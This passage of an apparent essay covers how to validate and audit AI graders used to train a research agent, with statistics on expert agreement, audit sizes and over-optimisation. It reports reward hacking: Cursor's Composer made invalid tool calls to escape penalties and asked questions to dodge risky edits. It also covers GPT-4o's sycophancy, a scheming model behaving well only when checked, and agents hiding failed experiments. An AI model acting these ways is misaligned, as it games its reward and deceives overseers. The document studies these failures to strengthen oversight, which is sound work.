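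*FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of planted errors that invalidate a paper's claims, uses papers of fairly high quality, because otherwise a model could lose marks for finding a genuine mistake instead of the planted one. It also uses recent papers, which models are less likely to have seen in training. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that searching the web won't directly turn up a planted error. A grader that found the original paper could still compare the two versions.

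A grader isn't ready to be used in training if it misses planted errors, and even if it finds them, it may still miss real ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 did substantially worse on 147 real errors from published corrections than on synthetic errors. The real ones depended more on background knowledge. A real mistake in a research report may also be harder to spot because the agent wrote everything else under the same misunderstanding, so nothing in the text contradicts it.

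Planted errors can test people as well. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), two model critics caught many more planted bugs than human contractors. The contractors took a median of 50 minutes per task but sometimes lacked the knowledge the code required. A laboratory should therefore test its specialists on its planted errors before treating their verdicts as the reference.

### Agreement with experts

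In the next test, specialists grade a sample of the agent's real reports that the builders didn't use to make the grader. This can expose faults that nobody thought to plant. Grading 100 reports at four hours each takes 400 hours.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, includes one of the largest comparisons of this kind. Experts judged a model's work against a human professional's, taking over an hour for each pair. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same judgments. Agreement between an expert's verdict H and the grader's verdict A is 1 − |H − A|, where a verdict is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is, and 0.5 for a tie.

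Other benchmarks publish similar figures. *PRBench* (2025) covers high-stakes professional reasoning, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses business cases, and *MKA* (2026) consists of professional tasks for AI agents.

| Benchmark | Measure | Grader with expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement on which work is better | 65.7% | 70.8% |
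| *PRBench* | Kappa, for each requirement | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten points | 40% | 46.7% |
| *MKA* | Agreement on each requirement | 96.2% | 99.8% |

Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In *MKA*, two graders who passed work at random, at the usual rates, would agree 57.6% of the time, so the observed agreement of 96.2% gives a kappa of about 0.91. Kappa is this high because the requirements are objective, such as a computed value or a required field. In the flattery report, reproducing the figures is an objective requirement, but deciding whether the test measures politeness takes judgment.

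The small gap in agreement in *GDPval* can hide a larger gap in accuracy. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, nobody calls a tie and mistakes are independent. Two experts who are each right with probability a agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². For this to equal 70.8%, each must be right 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with them 65.7% of the time must then be right 74% of the time, so it is eight points less accurate than the experts even though the gap in agreement is only five points. If the grader tends to make the same mistakes as the experts, it is right even less often for the same level of agreement.

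Agreement between the grader and experts also depends on whose work the grader judges. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. An agreement figure measured on last year's agent may therefore be too high for this year's. The grader also agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers.

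*PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate research papers, is closer to the laboratory's work. People graded attempts to replicate five papers against detailed rubrics, and an automatic judge built on o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 against their grades, at $66 per paper. The human grades were treated as correct, so any mistakes in them count against the judge. *MLR-Bench* (2025), which has AI agents write machine-learning papers, found that an AI judge's scores did not differ from a human reviewer's significantly more than two human reviewers' scores differed from each other. That test is easy to pass if the reviewers differ widely. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) found that agreement between models and people varied widely across 20 datasets, so a laboratory cannot assume that a figure from another task applies to its own.

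Software tests are graders too, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared them with human reviewers (METR, 2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to decide whether a change solves a real problem. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem, while others broke different code or were badly written. The agents were older models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had no chance to respond to feedback.

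Tests can also reject good work. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, but OpenAI describes a problem whose tests require a function with one particular name, which causes many valid solutions to fail. When OpenAI audited a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, human reviewers identified 249 of its 731 tasks as broken, while an automated pipeline flagged 200.

### How much a pass is worth

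Suppose 200 of the week's 1,000 reports are good. The grader passes 90% of the good reports and 10% of the bad ones, so it grades 90% of all reports correctly. But it passes 180 good reports and 80 bad ones, so only 69% of the reports that pass are good.

If g is the share of reports that are good, s the share of good reports that pass and f the share of bad reports that pass, then the share of passed reports that are good is

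gs / [gs + (1 − g)f].

With the same grader, the share of passed reports that are good is 90% when half of all reports are good and 32% when 5% are. A laboratory that tests its grader on 50 good and 50 bad reports will therefore measure 90%, but get 69% when it uses the grader on the real mixture. For 95% of passed reports to be good on that mixture, the grader could pass only 1.2% of the bad ones.

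Overall agreement hides this because most reports are bad and most bad reports are easy to reject. A grader that rejected everything would agree with the specialists 80% of the time. Its kappa would be 0, compared with 0.72 for the grader that is right 90% of the time, but kappa still combines both kinds of error in one number.

The laboratory should measure wrong passes and wrong rejections separately, since AI judges may make one kind of error more often than the other. *Idea2Plan* (2025) tested AI judges on research plans, using yes-or-no questions on which two people agreed 88.4% of the time. The best judge, GPT-5, had an F1 of 0.937, but every judge made more wrong passes than wrong rejections. Separate figures for new experimental designs are also useful, because a judge can be accurate overall but grade these designs poorly.

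### Ranking attempts at the same task

The share of passed reports that are good matters when the laboratory decides which reports to act on. Training needs another measure because it uses only the differences between attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score of the attempts at that task. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, calculate the correlation between the grader's advantages and the reference's for each task, then average these correlations over tasks. The result, which they call advantage correlation, runs from −1 to 1.

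Suppose the agent writes three reports on each of two projects.

| Report | Specialist's score | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| Project A, first report | 78 | 82 |
| Project A, second report | 80 | 80 |
| Project A, third report | 82 | 78 |
| Project B, first report | 38 | 42 |
| Project B, second report | 40 | 40 |
| Project B, third report | 42 | 38 |

Across all six reports, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.99, and with a pass mark of 60, the grader and the specialist agree on which reports pass. But the grader ranks the reports within each project in reverse order, so the advantage correlation is −1. Training on these scores would make the agent's worst reports more probable. Conversely, a grader that gave every report 30 points too few would fail many good reports but could still have an advantage correlation of 1.

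The measure fits training because of how a small update works. If η is the step size and A is the grader's advantage, one update changes the probability p of an attempt by roughly ηpA. The average reference score therefore changes by about

η × average of (grader's advantage × reference's advantage).

In the example, the products within each project are −4, 0 and −4, so the specialist's average score falls. If the products average more than zero, that score should rise.

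Ye and Benton tried this with reference scores from strong models instead of experts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored experiment plans by Claude Haiku 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored short stories by Qwen3-8B. Among graders built in similar ways, those with higher advantage correlation were better to train on. But in some later rounds, the reference score fell even though the correlation was positive. The formula applies only to one small training step from the agent's current attempts, and the correlation declines as training changes those attempts.

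Measuring the correlation cleanly took about 1,000 scored attempts. For the experiment plans, Ye and Benton used 16 attempts at each of 60 proposals, or 960 in total. Specialists would need 3,840 hours to grade that many research reports, at four hours each. A laboratory would probably have to use a stronger model for most of the reference scores and check that model against specialists on a smaller sample.

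### Holding back the experts

Sandwiching tests whether people could have built a good grader without expert help, as they will have to when the work is beyond every expert, whereas a test of agreement measures a finished grader. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The name refers to a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model, using any method except consulting the experts. When the non-experts think they have succeeded, the experts judge the result, and then everyone tries again with a better method. Sandwiching takes more work than a test of agreement because it needs non-experts' time as well as experts' verdicts, and often several rounds.

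Bowman and colleagues simplified the procedure by replacing experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. Participants answered exam questions on specialised subjects and questions about long stories they had only five minutes to consult. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
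| The assistant alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Majority vote of people with the assistant | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the assistant did better than either did alone, but they also became overconfident. When the group's vote on an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they couldn't check them. They saw the correct answer after each question, so they never had to decide for themselves whether their method was reliable. In a sandwiching test of the report grader, the non-experts shouldn't see the specialists' verdicts until they have committed to a grader.

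Ansh, writing on the Alignment Forum, suggests running such tests in fields that resemble the target but are easier to evaluate. For example, designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as alignment research, but people have made more progress on it. A laboratory could then test the same models it plans to use. But a scheming model could tell the fields apart and behave well only where people can check its work. To cover this case, Ansh describes a harsher test in which one team builds models that try to undermine the grading method, and another has to show that the method still works.

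### Results the grader can't have seen

An AI grader may score a report correctly only because the published result was in its training data. To prevent this, the laboratory can test the grader on research that finished after that data ends. The grader scores several reports or proposals on a question that was open at the time, and the laboratory compares the scores with what later work established. Because this comparison doesn't rely on specialists' judgments of the reports, it can reveal mistakes that the specialists and the grader share.

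Recent results are scarce, and the laboratory has to find new ones whenever it adopts a grader with more recent training data. It also has to make sure that the training data didn't include early drafts or talks. Redwood Research suggests controlling the data directly, if necessary by training a model from scratch on older material, which would make many more past discoveries available as tests. Training from scratch would cost much more, and the laboratory might end up testing a different model from the one it wants to use. Failed experiments also often go unpublished, so a grader could do well on tests drawn from published research by expecting every experiment to work.

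Unpublished research avoids some of these problems. Redwood Research points out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk both hold unpublished work that may resemble the hardest alignment research to check. It proposes testing whether AI systems can reproduce or improve on that work. A laboratory could test its grader on a mix of the original findings and flawed alternatives, and ask the original researchers how each line of work turned out. Such collections often include failures, but they are small and take a lot of their owners' time to prepare. They are also hard to reuse, because the material may end up in later training data. On conceptual questions, the owners' view of what worked is still only expert opinion.

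### Changing the quality of oversight on purpose

Even the best of these tests covers only work with a known answer. Redwood Research's experiment with deliberately limited oversight might help predict behaviour on work that nobody can check. Ideally, the results would form a chart relating behaviour on tasks of a given length and difficulty to the quality of oversight and the length of tasks in training, similar to the scaling laws that predict a model's performance from its size.

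Suppose the graders of four copies of the agent spend half an hour, one hour, two hours and four hours on each report. Specialists then spend 16 hours checking each report and find misleading conclusions in 16%, 12%, 9% and 6.75% of the copies' reports, respectively. Each doubling of grading time reduces the rate of misleading reports by a quarter. If the rate depends on grading time as a share of the time a full check takes, the experiment covers shares from 1/32 to 1/4. A project that needs 2,048 hours to check but gets only four has a share of 1/512, which is four halvings below 1/32. Extending the trend that far predicts that 16% × (4/3)⁴, or about 51%, of reports on such projects would be misleading.

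Nobody has shown that the ratio is what matters, and behaviour could change abruptly outside the tested range. Redwood Research expects the real measurements to be messy and the conclusions to rest partly on judgement. It would prefer a training method with a nearly flat line, so that the prediction hardly depends on how far the line is extended. The laboratory could also vary the agent's capability to see whether the trend holds for stronger models.

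A related test measures how much the laboratory has overestimated a training method by relying on a cheap grader. The laboratory uses the cheap grader to choose the best of several methods, then evaluates the winner with an expensive grader. If the winner's score falls by more than random error would explain, the laboratory has selected a method for getting high scores from the cheap grader.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, drew a chart of this kind for much simpler tasks. They trained models to classify text, with accurate labels at a notional $1 each and unreliable ones at $0.10. Buying only unreliable labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, buying only accurate ones worked best with $1,024 or more, and a mixture worked best in between. How much grading quality matters therefore depends partly on how many reports a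 laboratory can afford to grade, so a laboratory that varies only quality could draw the wrong conclusion.

### When the experts disagree

A reference judgement is hard to define when specialists disagree. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, three evaluators gave the same verdict on only three of 20 statements. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the statements, was 0.367. Even so, an automatic grader's ranking was close to the ranking by the evaluators' average scores, with a rank correlation of 0.718.

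Averaging helps because some of the disagreement is noise. If one evaluator's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k evaluators is kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]. With r = 0.367, averaging three evaluators gives a reliability of 0.63, and it takes seven to reach 0.8. As with averaging several gradings by one model, this does not correct mistakes that the evaluators share.

Specialists may also disagree because they are answering different questions. In *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation using an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Google researchers found that people judging software fixes had a kappa of only 0.307, but agreed much better when they used the same high-quality rubric. A less demanding question can also help. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already adopted, but on average rated these changes as 90%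 of the way to acceptance. They mostly disagreed about the finishing touches. A laboratory could therefore ask its specialists how much more work a report needs before anyone should rely on it.

If specialists still disagree after agreeing on a rubric and discussing the evidence, the laboratory shouldn't force a verdict. If three specialists would pass a report and two would fail it, the laboratory can record a reference score of 0.6 and exclude the report when it calculates how many bad reports the grader passes. It should also publish the share of disputed reports alongside the grader's accuracy. Otherwise a grader could appear to improve because the laboratory had excluded more of the hard cases.

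### How many reports to check

If the grader is right about a share p of n independent reports, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

For p = 90%, the margin is 5.9 points with 100 reports and 2.9 with 400. Small samples can leave a much wider margin. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent's code passed the tests on 38% of attempts at 18 tasks, with a margin of 19 points either way.

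The margin is wider for the figures that matter most. A random sample of 100 reports contains about 80 bad ones, so if the grader passes 10% of these, the margin on that rate is 6.6 points. Even if the laboratory knew everything else exactly, the share of passed reports that are good could be anywhere from 58% to 87%. Sampling directly from the passed reports is more efficient. Estimating a share of 69% to within five points takes 329 reports, or about 1,300 hours of specialists' time. The laboratory also needs a sample of the rejected reports to estimate how many good ones the grader rejects.

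These formulas treat every report as independent, but 16 reports on one project tend to share the same faults, so they provide less information than 16 reports on different projects. Ye and Benton account for this by resampling whole tasks as well as single attempts when they estimate their margins.

Measuring rare faults requires even larger samples. If specialists find no fabricated results in n passed reports, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean reports therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. If 260 reports pass each week, a 1% rate would mean that two or three of them contain fabricated results.

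## Running the training loop on live work

Tests before training measure how well the grader judges the agent at that point. Training then changes the agent, and the laboratory's projects change too, so a grader that was accurate in January may not be accurate in March. The laboratory therefore has to keep comparing the grader's scores with specialists' judgments for as long as it trains the agent on those scores.

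### One week of the loop

The weight update compares several attempts at the same task, but live work normally produces only one. Suppose the laboratory gives each of 250 projects to four copies of the agent, which makes 1,000 reports a week. It could then repeat these steps every week:

1. Collect the week's reports, leaving out any project whose stakes are too high for training.
2. Grade every report with the AI grader.
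3. Update the weights to make the better reports on each project more probable, and keep a copy of the old weights.
4. Pick 50 reports at random and send them to specialists, who write an assessment and give a score without seeing the grader's.
5. Compare the specialists' scores with the grader's scores for the same reports, and with the specialists' scores from earlier weeks.
6. If the grader and the specialists disagree more than they used to, refresh the grader with the specialists' assessments.
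7. If the specialists' scores have fallen, stop. Restore the last weights that did well with the specialists, and refresh the grader before training again.

The laboratory can't tell from the grader's scores when to stop training, because during over-optimisation they keep rising while the reference judgement falls. This happens because the agent has found ways to raise its scores without improving its reports. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so the laboratory keeps the old weights instead of relying on further training to repair the agent.

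### What the audit costs

Auditing 5% of the 1,000 reports at four hours each takes 200 expert hours a week, which is full-time work for five specialists. At $100 an hour, that costs $20,000 a week, compared with $3,000 or more to grade all 1,000 reports at Sauron's prices.

The audit can help the laboratory notice a decline. Suppose the specialists' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across reports. If the specialists audit n reports in each of two weeks, the two averages can easily differ by up to 1.96 × 15 × √(2/n) points by chance, so only a larger fall is good evidence of a decline.

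| Share audited | Reports a week | Expert hours a week | Smallest weekly fall that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 40 | 13.1 points |
| 5% | 50 | 200 | 5.9 points |
| 10% | 100 | 400 | 4.2 points |
| 20% | 200 | 800 | 2.9 points |

With a 5% audit, a decline of one point a week would be too small to detect from one week to the next. The laboratory can also compare the last four weeks with the four before, which lowers the detection threshold to 2.9 points. A decline of one point a week puts those averages four points apart, so the laboratory would probably detect it, but only after eight weeks and 8,000 reports.

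The grader's scores for the other 950 reports can make the audit more sensitive. If the grader's average for all 1,000 reports is 74, and the specialists score the audited reports an average of 6 points lower than the grader does, the laboratory can estimate that the specialists would have averaged 68 for the whole week. The uncertainty in this estimate depends mainly on how much the gap between grader and specialist varies from report to report. If the gap has a standard deviation of 9 points, the laboratory can detect a weekly fall of about 4 points with the same 200 hours.

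This works only if the audited reports are a random sample. Ye and Benton tried choosing the items on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, or on which it disagreed most with the expert, but neither method produced a better grader than random choice. Lambert, however, cites research in which the best mix of feedback sent hard items to people and most of the rest to AI. A laboratory that wants specialists to settle disputed reports should have them do so in addition to the random audit and leave those reports out of the averages.

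A laboratory also has to decide how many specialists should read each report. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators compared each pair of replies. A grader trained on one randomly chosen label per pair scored 71.0% on a test set of unanimous pairs, and one trained only on unanimous labels scored 70.9%. Single labels were much less useful for testing. The first grader improved by 4.1 points with training when tested on the unanimous pairs, but by only 1.2 points when tested on single labels, because noise in those labels hid most of the gain. A laboratory could therefore have one specialist assess most of the audited reports and keep a smaller set, with three specialists each, for testing the grader. Nie and colleagues caution that work requiring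 factual precision may need stricter agreement than chat does.

### An experiment with AI experts

Ye and Benton ran a version of this loop with their two pairs of models, using Claude Opus models in place of specialists. Claude Opus 4.1 judged 1,000-word stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged experiment plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku read real proposals from two training programmes for alignment researchers and had to plan the best first experiment for each proposal that could be done in about a week. The Opus models wrote a detailed critique before giving a score out of 100. The grader started as a copy of the model in training.

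To find the best achievable performance, Ye and Benton first trained directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. The average expert score rose by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then measured how much of this gain cheaper methods could recover.

| Grader | Stories: gain recovered | Plans: gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
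| Instructions updated during training | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert verdicts | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned during training, fewer verdicts | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned during training, more verdicts | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The fixed grader improved the stories by about 3 points and the plans by about 7. Within a few hundred training steps, the grader's scores were still rising but the expert's had begun to fall. Even these small gains depended on an audit in which Ye and Benton checked the model with the expert every 50 to 100 steps and kept the version from just before the decline.

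To update the grader's instructions, they had the expert model write rubrics based on ten of its critiques and the grader's judgments of the same work. They produced 10 or 20 rubrics at a time, tested each one against the expert's scores, and averaged the grades from the best three. After every 50 training steps, they collected 100 verdicts from the expert. If the expert's average score had fallen by more than a standard deviation, they wrote new rubrics.

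Most of the improvement came from the early rubrics. For Haiku, the updated rubrics did no better than the fixed grader. Although the method seems to need only ten critiques at a time, the story experiment used about 3,000 expert verdicts, mostly to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Putting complete examples of the expert's grading into the instructions usually worked worse than using rubrics. The exception was using a separate set of examples for each story topic, which also recovered about 35% but didn't help Haiku.

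Fine-tuning changes the grader's weights so that it learns to write the expert's assessments itself. Ye and Benton started with 3,000 to 20,000 assessments of the untrained model's work. They trained the model for 250 to 800 steps, had the expert assess a batch of its new work, fine-tuned the grader on those assessments, and continued training the model. The initial set of assessments has to be large, because fine-tuning on a small number made the story grader agree less with the expert than before.

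A further test shows that refreshing the grader mattered. Ye and Benton used the story grader from each round to train a new copy of Qwen3-8B from the beginning. The graders from the second and third rounds could reproduce the full gain, but the first-round grader, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, could not. All of the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained model's stories. The difference appeared only after several hundred training steps, so testing the graders before training would not have revealed it.

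A laboratory with human specialists wouldn't have time to copy this method. Even the smallest starting batch, 3,000 assessments, would take 12,000 hours, or 60 weeks at 50 reports a week. The laboratory could instead start from written reviews it already has, or have a stronger model write most of the assessments, as it might for the reference scores.

### Why critiques worked better than scores

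Ye and Benton also trained a story grader to predict only the expert's score, using as much data as their largest fine-tuning run. Each refresh restored its agreement with the expert, but over-optimisation began again within 200 steps. Graders trained on complete assessments were much more robust.

A score alone doesn't show why a story is good or bad. If the weaker stories in a batch also happen to be shorter, a grader can predict many of the scores from length, and training with that grader will then make the stories longer. A critique might point out that the ending contradicts the opening, which the grader can look for in stories of any length. In one variation, Ye and Benton showed the grader the expert's critique without the score, had it write its own assessment, and then trained it to write that assessment without seeing the critique. This worked as well as giving it both the critique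 and the score.

However, the score-only grader also produced its number directly, whereas the others wrote out their reasoning first. Some of the advantage may therefore come from reasoning before scoring rather than from the extra information in the critiques. Either way, written assessments are worth collecting, since a specialist who has spent four hours on a report needs only a few more minutes to explain the score.

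### What a stand-in expert leaves untested

The expert model provided both the training signal and the measure of success. Recovering 100% of the gain means that Opus scored Haiku's plans as highly as plans from a model trained directly on Opus's scores, which doesn't establish that the experiments would have worked. Training on Opus's scores for too long also made the model's outputs too alike, so Ye and Benton had to choose by hand where to stop.

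Opus may also be easier for Haiku to imitate than a human specialist, because both models come from the same company and may judge plans in similar ways. Opus can write thousands of critiques on request, whereas specialists would take days to return theirs and would disagree with one another more than one model disagrees with itself. Opus was also much more capable than the models it supervised, which may not be true of specialists who audit a strong research agent. Ye and Benton restrict their method to work that people can judge but don't have time to judge in bulk. They ran each version only once or twice.

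### How often to check and refresh

In the Haiku experiment, each training step used 128 plans, eight for each of 16 proposals. At that rate, the laboratory's 1,000 weekly reports would supply about eight steps a week. The 50 steps that Ye and Benton allowed between checks would take more than six weeks, and the 250 steps between refreshes of Haiku's fine-tuned grader would take 32 weeks. A weekly audit is therefore frequent compared with their checks, provided that each step on research reports changes the agent by a similar amount.

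A grader can also go out of date because the work changes. Nie and colleagues collected new human comparisons of chatbot replies roughly once a month and retrained their grader each time. The table shows how often each version picked the reply that people preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Grader's latest training data | September test | October test | November test | December test |
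|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each grader did much worse on the next month's comparisons, and retraining restored its accuracy without lowering it on earlier ones. On comparisons from live conversations with annotators, the September grader got only 50.3% right in October. Chat about invented characters may change faster than research does, but 32 weeks between retrainings still looks far too long. The laboratory could retrain its grader monthly, or sooner if the weekly audit shows growing disagreement.

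Fresh tasks also help the model itself. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on two sets of conversations, one with the latest version of the model and one with older versions. Active users engaged 10.6% more with the model trained on the first set.

Between refreshes, an AI system can look for new faults without waiting for specialists. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model periodically reads recent outputs and writes penalties for bad habits that the grader seems to reward. A judge then applies the penalties to every new output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the original grader alone eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks, while the penalties allowed longer training and produced better final results. The penalties still helped after the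 researchers retrained the grader on the discovered faults. The method can correct only faults that the language model recognises, so it can't replace the audit.

Some habits persist even when the grader ignores them. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text their grader saw, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model was copying the style of earlier replies in the conversations it trained on. A research agent that reads its own old reports as background could pick up habits the same way, so the laboratory should clean up those reports as well as the grader.

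Meta also found a warning sign that needs no new expert verdicts. It compared each new version with the last using two graders, one trained on users' conversations and the other on internal ones. For version 12, the first grader scored the new model's replies higher 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%, while the second did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta tried version 12 on real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats such a disagreement as a sign of over-optimisation and tries to keep the new model's win rate below 65%. The next three versions improved engagement again. The 65% limit comes from a few releases of one product, so another developer would have to find its own.

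### Learning from what users do

A product with millions of users can replace some paid verdicts with their behaviour. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and users either accept or ignore each suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

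0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gets more reward by making a suggestion when p is above 25% and showing nothing when it is below. The actual reward is more complicated and depends, for example, on the size of each suggestion.

This kind of training requires suggestions from the current version of the model, since data from an older version no longer gives a correct estimate of how to change the weights. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often.

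Cursor has extended the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated programming environments reproduce the computer well but not the person using it. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate that person. In about five hours, each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In trials with users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent review would be.

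Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A laboratory that left crashed projects out of its training data would create the same incentive.

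Another part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users are trying to get something done and will complain. This is plausible when a failure is obvious, as with a broken command. Users are less likely to complain about a fault they enjoy or can't see.

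Nie and colleagues give several reasons for not using user behaviour as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a helpful clarifying question, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured long answers over questions. Many users gave their thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common. Some kinds of conversation attracted far more positive reactions than others, so a grader could score well by recognising the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the reply. Meta used predictions of user behaviour only to help choose example replies for fine-tuning.

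*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, by Ye, Dong and colleagues, proposes extracting reusable lessons instead of scores from records of a model's use, then training those lessons into the weights. A laboratory using this approach would still need to audit the agent's work, since a mistaken lesson would spread as easily as a correct one.

### When users like the fault

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier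 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. Its results on standard test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said users were also more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response.

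OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The user trial failed as an audit because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. People who enjoy flattery will give it a thumbs-up, prefer it in a comparison and keep using the model. Meta's trials have a similar weakness, since they measure engagement. Version 12 did badly in them because users lost interest in it, but a model that kept users engaged by flattering them would probably have passed.

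The research laboratory could make this mistake by asking the people who commissioned each report whether it was useful. Those people might prefer reports that confirm what they expected, and surveying them again would give the same result. The specialists in the audit should therefore have no stake in the result, and they should check the evidence before they score a report. They should also have the authority to delay a release over a concern they can't express as a number. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when its user trials look good.

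### How long to wait before release

A delay gives the laboratory time to find a bad update before it affects much work, but the agent also learns later from its mistakes. Cursor waits only long enough to run its tests. Meta tries each new model for seven days, typically on 10% of its traffic, with another 10% using the current version for comparison. A trial of that length at the research laboratory would increase the delay in the regret bound from one week to two.

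A short trial would also detect only large problems. Suppose the specialists audit 25 reports by the new version and 25 by the old. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, only a difference of more than 8.3 points between the two averages would be distinguishable from chance. The trial is more sensitive if both versions work on the same projects, because some projects lead to better reports than others, and comparing the versions project by project removes that variation. It also helps to test for known faults, such as unreported experiments, on tasks where the right answer is clear.

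Some faults will still get through, and a fault found late can affect more than one model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality favoured words for creatures. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had the "Nerdy" personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

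Misleading conclusions are harder to spot than goblins. If the laboratory discovers after eight weeks that the agent has been hiding failed experiments, restoring the old weights will correct the agent's future work but leave 8,000 doubtful reports in circulation. The laboratory should record which version of the agent wrote each report and which later projects relied on it. It can then regrade the affected reports with the refreshed grader, starting with those that people have already acted on, and keep them all out of future training data until they pass.

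## Grading long projects and late results

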